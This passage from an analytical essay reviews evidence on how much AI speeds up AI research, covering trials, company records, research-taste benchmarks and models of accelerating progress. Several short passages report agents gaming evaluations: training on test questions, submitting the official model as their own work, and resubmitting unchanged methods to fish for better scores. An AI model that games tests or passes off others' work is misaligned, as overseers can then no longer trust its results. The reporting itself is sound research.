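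Companies' records of their own work give a more direct comparison. In November 2026 OpenAI reported how often its coding agents complete real research tasks without help. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Taken at face value, these figures put the agents' 50% horizon at roughly two to three hours, though METR had measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6 months earlier.

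Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from data of this kind at OpenAI and Google that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing every month. The first claim is well supported. METR warns against reading its horizons as the length of an ordinary working task, and Epoch AI's Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work. The claim that the gap is growing is less certain, because OpenAI's staff may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, success on the longer tasks nearly tripled between March and November.

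In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, its agents did better at some other tasks than at some kinds of coding. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of those that involved answering technical questions, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Such code is often expensive to check because a fault may show up only when the system runs at full scale. The agents also succeeded at only 29% of the tasks that involved building environments for training and evaluating AI. Greenblatt had noted that it isn't easy to verify whether an environment is any good. If an agent built one with a poorly designed grader, later agents trained in it would learn to cheat.

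## How much AI already speeds up the building of AI

OpenAI's success rates don't measure speed. An agent that completes 46% of short research tasks saves time only if writing the requests, checking the results and redoing the failures takes less time than doing all the tasks without it. To measure the speedup, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who work without it, and it is getting hard to find people who work without it.

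### Randomized trials

METR ran the best-controlled test between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers brought 246 real tasks from codebases they knew well, according to Dubach. After they described each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

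The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025, but the misjudgment still matters. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The AI Futures Project has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping with AI research when it published AI 2027.

METR (2026) then reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first trial. With AI, these ten needed 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The two groups were therefore about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, though both intervals include zero effect.

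METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many of the developers who expected the most from AI refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

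Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take five hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no speedup. But all ten would take 65 hours by hand and 47 with AI, a speedup of 1.38 times.

METR had other problems too. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some said the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, which makes the finished work hard to compare.

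We can only guess how large the hidden effect might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%. But reweighting the data can't account for developers who never signed up. METR could stop developers from picking tasks by having each one use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of the keen users would decline to take part.

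The trials leave little doubt that AI's effect on experienced programmers improved during 2025. They don't show what the effect is in late 2026, and they measured work on open-source software rather than AI research.

### Records of what developers produce

Company records cover far more people than a trial can, including those who would never give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests (sets of code changes that are submitted for review and then added to the shared codebase). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer's monthly total had risen from 21.2 merged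 pull requests to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after that developer started using AI, and compared this with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. If a developer went from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.36.

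The main estimate is 1.46 times at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with colleagues who haven't started yet, give average effects of about 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the steep rise across the company in early 2026 as a general trend. The same records therefore support estimates from 1.14 to 2.09, depending largely on how much of that rise one credits to AI.

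The gain grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to about twice after nine. He and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the later growth came from better models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and how much came from practice. When they pretended that a new model had come out in August 2025, a month without a release, they found as large a jump as for the real releases.

He and colleagues found little sign that people cheated to meet the public target, which they could easily have done by splitting pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the additional pull requests contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These findings don't show how useful the extra code was.

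Reviewers had more work because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while AI reviewers came to cover 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, though that measure would miss code that works today but causes problems in a year.

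He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company set no limits on AI use and encouraged experiments. Conditions at AI companies are at least as favourable. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, and Anthropic was only founded in 2021. AI companies also use more AI. Developers at the company studied were spending $856 each a month on Claude Code in April 2026, while the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by August. If the gains keep growing with use, 1.46 could be too low for OpenAI.

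Pull requests are still some way from a finished product, however. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who use all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

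| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output relative to similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Summaries of this work often give the 2.8 for commits as a "180% increase". With AI, these developers would appear 17 times as productive if measured by lines of code, but 30% more productive if measured by releases.

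Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI supplies and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with human effort fixed and equal weights chosen purely for illustration, this gives

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3),

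where code equals 1 before AI. Twice as much code then raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa used for AI research has an elasticity of 1 and therefore no ceiling. A company can raise the ceiling by giving AI the later stages too, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with review.

The team also found that new apps have become more common since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, with little change on the software site SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find the good ones.

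I would be careful about applying the 30% to AI companies. Demirer and colleagues note that their data leave out internal software, and a tool that speeds up a training run never appears in an app store and may never have a release. The pattern does carry over, with the measured gain shrinking as the measure gets closer to what people actually want.

AI companies have few public records of how much AI speeds up their own work. One exception is the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to write each change that 41 core contributors made. By these estimates, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than an engineer could in 24 hours without AI. The share was 2% a year earlier, though that was only two days out of 101, and about 1% over the following two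 quarters. The clear rise came in 2026, after the improvement in coding agents that Karpathy noticed in December.

Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have written less code, or something simpler, rather than spend 30 hours writing the same code by hand. The estimates are also rough, since for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. They are decent evidence that output rose, but unreliable as a measure of how much.

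### What AI companies report about themselves

The share of code written by AI gets the most attention. At Anthropic, it passed 80% of the code merged into production in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when it includes scripts and experimental code.

Neither share measures how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she still writes 100 and her AI writes another 400, AI's share is 80% and total output is five times what it was. If she writes 20 and the AI writes 80, AI's share is still 80%, but total output hasn't changed. She may have saved time in the second case, or she may have spent that time checking the AI's code.

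In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

Earlier answers were much lower. In a September 2025 survey of Claude Sonnet 4.5 users, the median was 1.25 times, and the AI Futures Project interprets the two results as a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the September respondents came from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the later poll covered the research teams generally. In another survey, Anthropic staff reported a 50% boost. Answers from within one company evidently depend a good deal on who is asked and how, so I trust the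 direction of the trend more than the rate of increase.

In METR's trial, developers who thought they were 20% faster were about 16% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same proportion, their fourfold estimate would fall to a little under threefold, but the people and tools were different, so there is no strong reason to think the proportion is the same. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also pointed to its research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to surveys like Anthropic's.

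Even honest answers can overstate the speedup if people count the time they would have spent on work that nobody would have done without AI. In the survey with the 50% boost, such work made up 27% of what Claude helped with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because it wouldn't have assigned anybody to them for that long.

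In September 2026 Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

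The rise is striking, and it tracks research more closely than lines of code do, but it doesn't measure speed. Even if the 26% now took no human time and the rest took as long as before, people would get through their work only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), assuming that 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time. The real gain could be larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervision takes time. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, producing a lot of output for people to read.

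OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. Before June, they had run for less time than the humans worked. The figure counts all running time, whether or not the work was useful, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total.

OpenAI found that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Each researcher ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to AI alone.

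One of the more convincing signs of a speedup is that researchers at OpenAI post fewer requests in the internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help. OpenAI says the requests don't seem to have moved to another channel staffed by people. One team has also stopped holding office hours. A count of code would miss delays such as waiting for a colleague to explain why an experiment won't start. Even so, OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than its figures for code and experiments.

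Google's account is the least specific. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, the company says it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This could mean that AI makes the company's work 5% faster or five times as fast.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Two estimates from Anthropic could both be true, though they look contradictory. In March 2026 its researchers said they produced four times as much with AI, and in April Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

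Take the poll at its word, but suppose that the fourfold gain applies only to coding, and that coding used to take half of researchers' time. Kwa's formula then makes the researchers 4^0.5, or 2, times as productive. On the same chips, Greenblatt's formula turns that into 2^0.55, or 1.46, times the research progress. With his allowance for larger training runs, overall progress is then

(⅔ × 1.46) + ⅓ = 1.31

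times as fast. A fourfold gain in coding has become 31%.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. Kokotajlo's middle estimate in August 2026 was that AI doubled coding speed at the leading companies. The AI Futures Project also reports a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI made all the human work in AI research 1.7 times as productive.

| Starting assumption | Researchers' productivity | Research progress | Overall AI progress |
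|---|---|---|---|
| Coding is 2 times as fast | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| All human work is 1.7 times as fast | 1.7 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Coding is 4 times as fast | 2 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| All human work is 4 times as fast | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |

Progress doesn't double even in the last row, which uses the most generous reading of the poll. Under these formulas, coding would have to be about 28 times as fast to double progress on its own.

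The exponents are guesses, so the second decimal place isn't meaningful. With a staff exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.55, the last figure in the third row would be 1.15 or 1.42. The formulas also ignore the possibility that better code reduces the resources each experiment needs, which would raise all the results. The table shows that the two statements are compatible, but it can't establish the actual speedup at Anthropic.

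I estimate that by the middle of 2026, AI made coding at the leading companies perhaps two or three times as fast, and AI progress as a whole something like 15% to 50% faster. The trials point to smaller speedups, but I put little weight on them because the heaviest users stayed out. I also discount the staff polls, which point to larger speedups, because METR found that people misjudge their own speed.

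This could already be out of date. Anthropic's judgment about its overall pace dates from April, and the share of work that Claude leads rose from about 1% to 26% between March and August. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level at which AI progress would become self-reinforcing. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR objected that the company's argument did not account for the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

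## Whether systems that code well can also do research

The largest speedups that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect would require AI to choose experiments and interpret the results as well as write code. Researchers have tested AI on tasks ranging from improving a known score to answering a question with no published answer. The same model can beat experts at one end of this range and fail badly at the other.

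### Raising a known score

METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on AI engineering problems in 2024. Since then, agents have beaten experts at several other tasks of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, including training a model of roughly GPT-2's level more efficiently and improving the software that runs automated experiments. By April 2026, the best model on Anthropic's training-code exercise had far surpassed what a skilled person achieves in a working day.

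In all of these tasks, the agent starts with something that works and tries to improve a metric. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a broader task, post-training, which is the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small raw model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to decide how to train the model.

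In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to complete Python functions. It found about 203,000 training examples, wrote a filter to remove anything copied from the test, and started training. The training timed out after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an unrelated error, then trained again on 30,000. Gemma then solved 37.3% of the problems, up from none, and running the agent cost $4.62. The work was competent, but estimating the training time at the start would have saved almost six hours.

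The human point of comparison is the official version of each model, which its developer post-trained. Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the official versions, so it closed 36% of the gap. Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B, compared with 4.5% for the raw model and 44.8% for the official version. That closes 79% of the gap, though a result for one model isn't strictly comparable with an average over four. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version at calling software tools and fell furthest behind it at creative writing.

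The comparison is unfair to both sides. Expert teams used thousands of chip-hours to build the official versions, but they wanted models that were good at many things, while the agents had to raise only one score at a time. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting the official model as their own work.

### Answering an open question

None of this tests whether AI can decide what to measure. The best-known attempt to have AI do a whole research project is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025, its developers sent three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a leading AI conference. One passed the first round of review, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. They described the system in *Nature* in March 2026.

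The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If each of the three manuscripts had that chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time, so the result is poor evidence that the paper was any good. It is still good evidence that AI can carry a project from idea to finished paper.

Peer review is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a top AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the acceptances.

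In a different method, called a shadow evaluation, an AI agent received the central question of a research paper that wasn't public yet, so it couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper had spent months on the same question, and they graded the agent's result like a conference submission.

They did this with two papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and one on how to detect that the data reaching a certain kind of model has drifted from what it can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running itself, and chips for experiments.

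The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

The researchers who graded the two papers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents did poorly when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on data drift tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned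 to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours.

The agents also had AI reviewers criticize their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

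Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several of the researchers who designed the study, including Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers also told the agents to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the agents to write up a failure. But bias can't easily explain complaints as specific as hand-picked data and tests that were too small, especially when AI reviewers made the same complaints. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried one of the questions with different software, it found real data to work with but repeated most of the mistakes. The result is strong evidence about these papers but only suggestive about AI research in general.

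A month later, the same model got a much better result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 for research on alignment, which means getting AI to behave as its developers intend. They picked ten common failures, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and posted the result for the other agents to see.

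The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

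Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest. The human researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the agents could keep trying. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck. Most of the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught was agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

The paper lists other limits too. Every failure already had a benchmark, and the study didn't test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas than the 28 who took part.

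The agents weren't especially original, either. When they worked on the habit of agreeing with users, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach already in the literature. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. This might mean they no longer need human guidance, or just that the starting point hardly matters when agents can try 150 methods and see a score for each.

That steady supply of scores is the main difference between the two studies. Agents working on alignment quickly found out whether an idea had worked, while agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and whether a disappointing result was due to a bad idea or a bad test.

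### Measuring research taste

This kind of judgment is part of research taste, which is hard to separate from coding and writing when an AI does a whole project. Researchers use narrower tests to try to isolate taste.

In the simplest test, a model reads about two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing. But models can learn to do this. Chan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that AI can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to pick the better idea, and their predictions held up when the researchers reworded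 the ideas or changed their order.

Records of past experiments also help. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), led by Amazon researchers, collected more than 2,600 of them. For the same number of experiments, a model that chose which ones to run found improvements 15.8% larger with lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting than without them, and 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings. These lessons sometimes helped more than switching to a better model.

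Picking between ideas that someone else supplied is still a small part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more of it. Each participant, human or AI, gets a research problem and 40 hours on one H100 chip. One published sample problem is to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pile of five billion in nine languages. (The problems used in the actual test are secret.) The participant describes an experiment, a coding agent carries it out and reports back, and the participant decides what to try next. Everyone uses the same coding agent, so a participant's own coding skill doesn't count.

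Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing an expert would need to match the AI:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours ÷ AI's chip-hours, for the same score.

An AI that needs 20 hours to reach the score an expert reaches in 40 has a multiplier of 2. At least two of the 24 recruited experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each task was used as the standard.

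Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it would need about 17 hours of experiments to get as far as the expert does in 40. An average run cost $282, while a human expert's cost $9,123. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

That is the best evidence so far that AI can have better taste than skilled researchers, at least on problems with a clear score. But the models' final scores, ignoring how quickly they were reached, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speedup. The speed at which AI matches the expert's result is improving much faster than its ability to surpass that result.

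Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check whether the submissions contained new ideas. It found that none of the 540 AI submissions included a component that didn't already exist in the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something, so the test can't show whether AI is less inventive than people.

The strongest human experts read their results more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1 did. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

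A clear score may also matter. In a modified version of four tasks, the AI knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, and AI looks weaker in tests that come closer to doing so. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models scored about 18% for matching ideas, on a scale where human research communities score 100%. Unusual ideas aren't necessarily bad, but when experts compared the proposals with real papers without knowing which were which, they rated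 the AI proposals furthest behind on likelihood of success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals that no human paper resembled.

In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents each proposed five first experiments that needed few resources. For the larger models, about three of the five were worthwhile. The agents were worse at picking the best of their own proposals, since their top choice was not detectably better than the one they had written first. Other language models judged the proposals, which is weaker evidence than expert opinion or real experimental results.

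A model can be excellent at writing programs and still struggle to work out why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state of the art at software engineering. Yet according to Chan and colleagues, it fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Whether taste will follow coding

AI's research taste might catch up with its coding after a short delay, because similar training could improve both. A company can hide the results of finished experiments, have a model predict them, and reward correct predictions. It can also turn whole research jobs into training tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many post-training tasks for models to attempt and learn from. The rapid rise in TasteVal scores may have happened without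 any direct training for taste, in which case companies could still gain a lot by training for it.

Alternatively, taste might continue to lag because the feedback is slow and noisy. A program's tests may take minutes, and a fix usually either passes or fails. But suppose a new training method raises a model's average score by 1 point, while identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. To make the expected difference twice its standard error, a researcher would need 32 runs with the method and 32 without it. At ten hours on one chip per run, the comparison would take 640 chip-hours.

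For small experiments, though, the cost isn't prohibitive. Each record that the Amazon-led team collected took about 66 chip-hours, or about $165 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use. That is much less than the $2,400 of computing that Mechanize estimates for training on one task. An AI company can also draw on years of its own experiments.

Feedback is far scarcer for the biggest decisions. A company that trains a large model for three months can't try 150 versions, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. Good taste in small experiments may carry over to large ones, but nobody has published a test of that.

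Human judgment can stand in for slow results only if people can recognize good research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in some alignment research they can't, because the work may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. A company that rewarded a model for research its staff found convincing could therefore teach it to make mistakes that are hard to spot.

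AI reviewers have a similar weakness. They found many of the real faults in the two shadow-evaluation papers, so a company might use them to grade research during training. But because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers had recognized poor work or would have rejected any paper.

The hidden-score experiment gives a rough estimate of how far AI without a clear score lags behind AI with one. Hiding the score cut the two models' multipliers to 49% and 40% of their normal values, a loss of a little over one doubling. At one doubling every three months, the lag would be only three to four months. This estimate depends on four tasks and a trend less than a year old, and the models did not have to choose the problem themselves.

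Claude Opus 4.8's results suggest a longer delay. Its TasteVal multiplier was 0.84, close to that of the best experts, and its alignment methods beat the human proposals, yet the same model wrote the papers that were rejected in the shadow evaluation. At least in mid-2026, near-expert skill at scored experiments wasn't enough for open-ended research. On balance, the evidence favours a short delay for designing small experiments and a longer one for deciding what is worth studying, though much less data supports the longer delay.

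More shadow evaluations would be the most useful test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run them with newer models. If the original authors begin to accept AI papers within a year or so of AI passing the experts on TasteVal, taste probably follows from the same training. The evidence would be even stronger if a model trained only on small experiments could predict which large ones would succeed.

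If multipliers on scored tasks keep doubling while authors keep rejecting the papers, slow feedback is the likelier explanation for the gap, but the reasons for rejection would matter. Agents that forget instructions or misjudge a deadline have trouble with long tasks in general, and more training on long coding jobs might fix that. Agents that manage their time well but still abandon good ideas after one weak test, or defend bad ones for days, would lack taste.

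## Whether fully automated research would keep accelerating

If AI acquired research taste as well as coding skill and took over all the labour of AI research, progress would probably be faster than it is today, but it is harder to say whether it would keep accelerating. Each improvement in AI enlarges the workforce looking for the next one, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. If the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates even without new chips, which people call a software intelligence explosion. If the difficulty grows faster, each advance takes longer than the last.

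### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard equation for this contest, which goes back to a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

- *A* is the quality of AI software. On the simplest reading it measures efficiency, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.
- dA/dt is the speed at which *A* rises.
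- *E* is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers help. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) says how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

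growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β.

With a fixed workforce, every doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

After full automation the workforce grows by itself. If the chips stay the same, then *E* = *k* × *A*, where *k* is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β).

Each doubling of *A* now doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes ideas harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. So progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Writers on the subject usually express this as a ratio called the returns to research effort:

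r = λ ÷ β.

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, slows down if *r* is below 1, and continues at a steady percentage rate if *r* is exactly 1.

The step from *A* to *E* is easy to justify when better software makes AI cheaper to run. But better software can also produce a smarter AI from the same training compute, which gives the company better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, though they admit this is questionable.

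### What happens above and below the line

In the worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, both averages from historical data on three areas of AI research, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability.

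For comparison, if λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | Months, if r = 1.39 | Months, if r = 1 | Months, if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 75 |

For progress to become ten times as fast in the first case, software has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the series:

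4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The formula can't stay true for long after that. If doubling times kept shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.24 months, or just under 19. The company would reach ten times today's speed in month 17 and infinitely good software two months later. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He compares the formula to a model of exponential growth in an animal population, which can fit the early years very well and then fail when the food runs out. Chips can perform only a limited number of operations a second, and some problems have to be solved in order, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, though nobody knows how many doublings would come first.

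The 17 months also depend on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain below a factor of two. Ord's version of the same equation doesn't allow λ above 1. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* at 1.39, but progress then takes about 17 doublings and 32 months to become ten times as fast. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply.

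*r* also doesn't measure how fast progress is when automation begins. Forethought thought the automated workforce might cut the first doubling to one month. Even with *r* at 0.8, about seven doublings would then fit into the first year, compared with fewer than three at today's pace.

### Estimates of r

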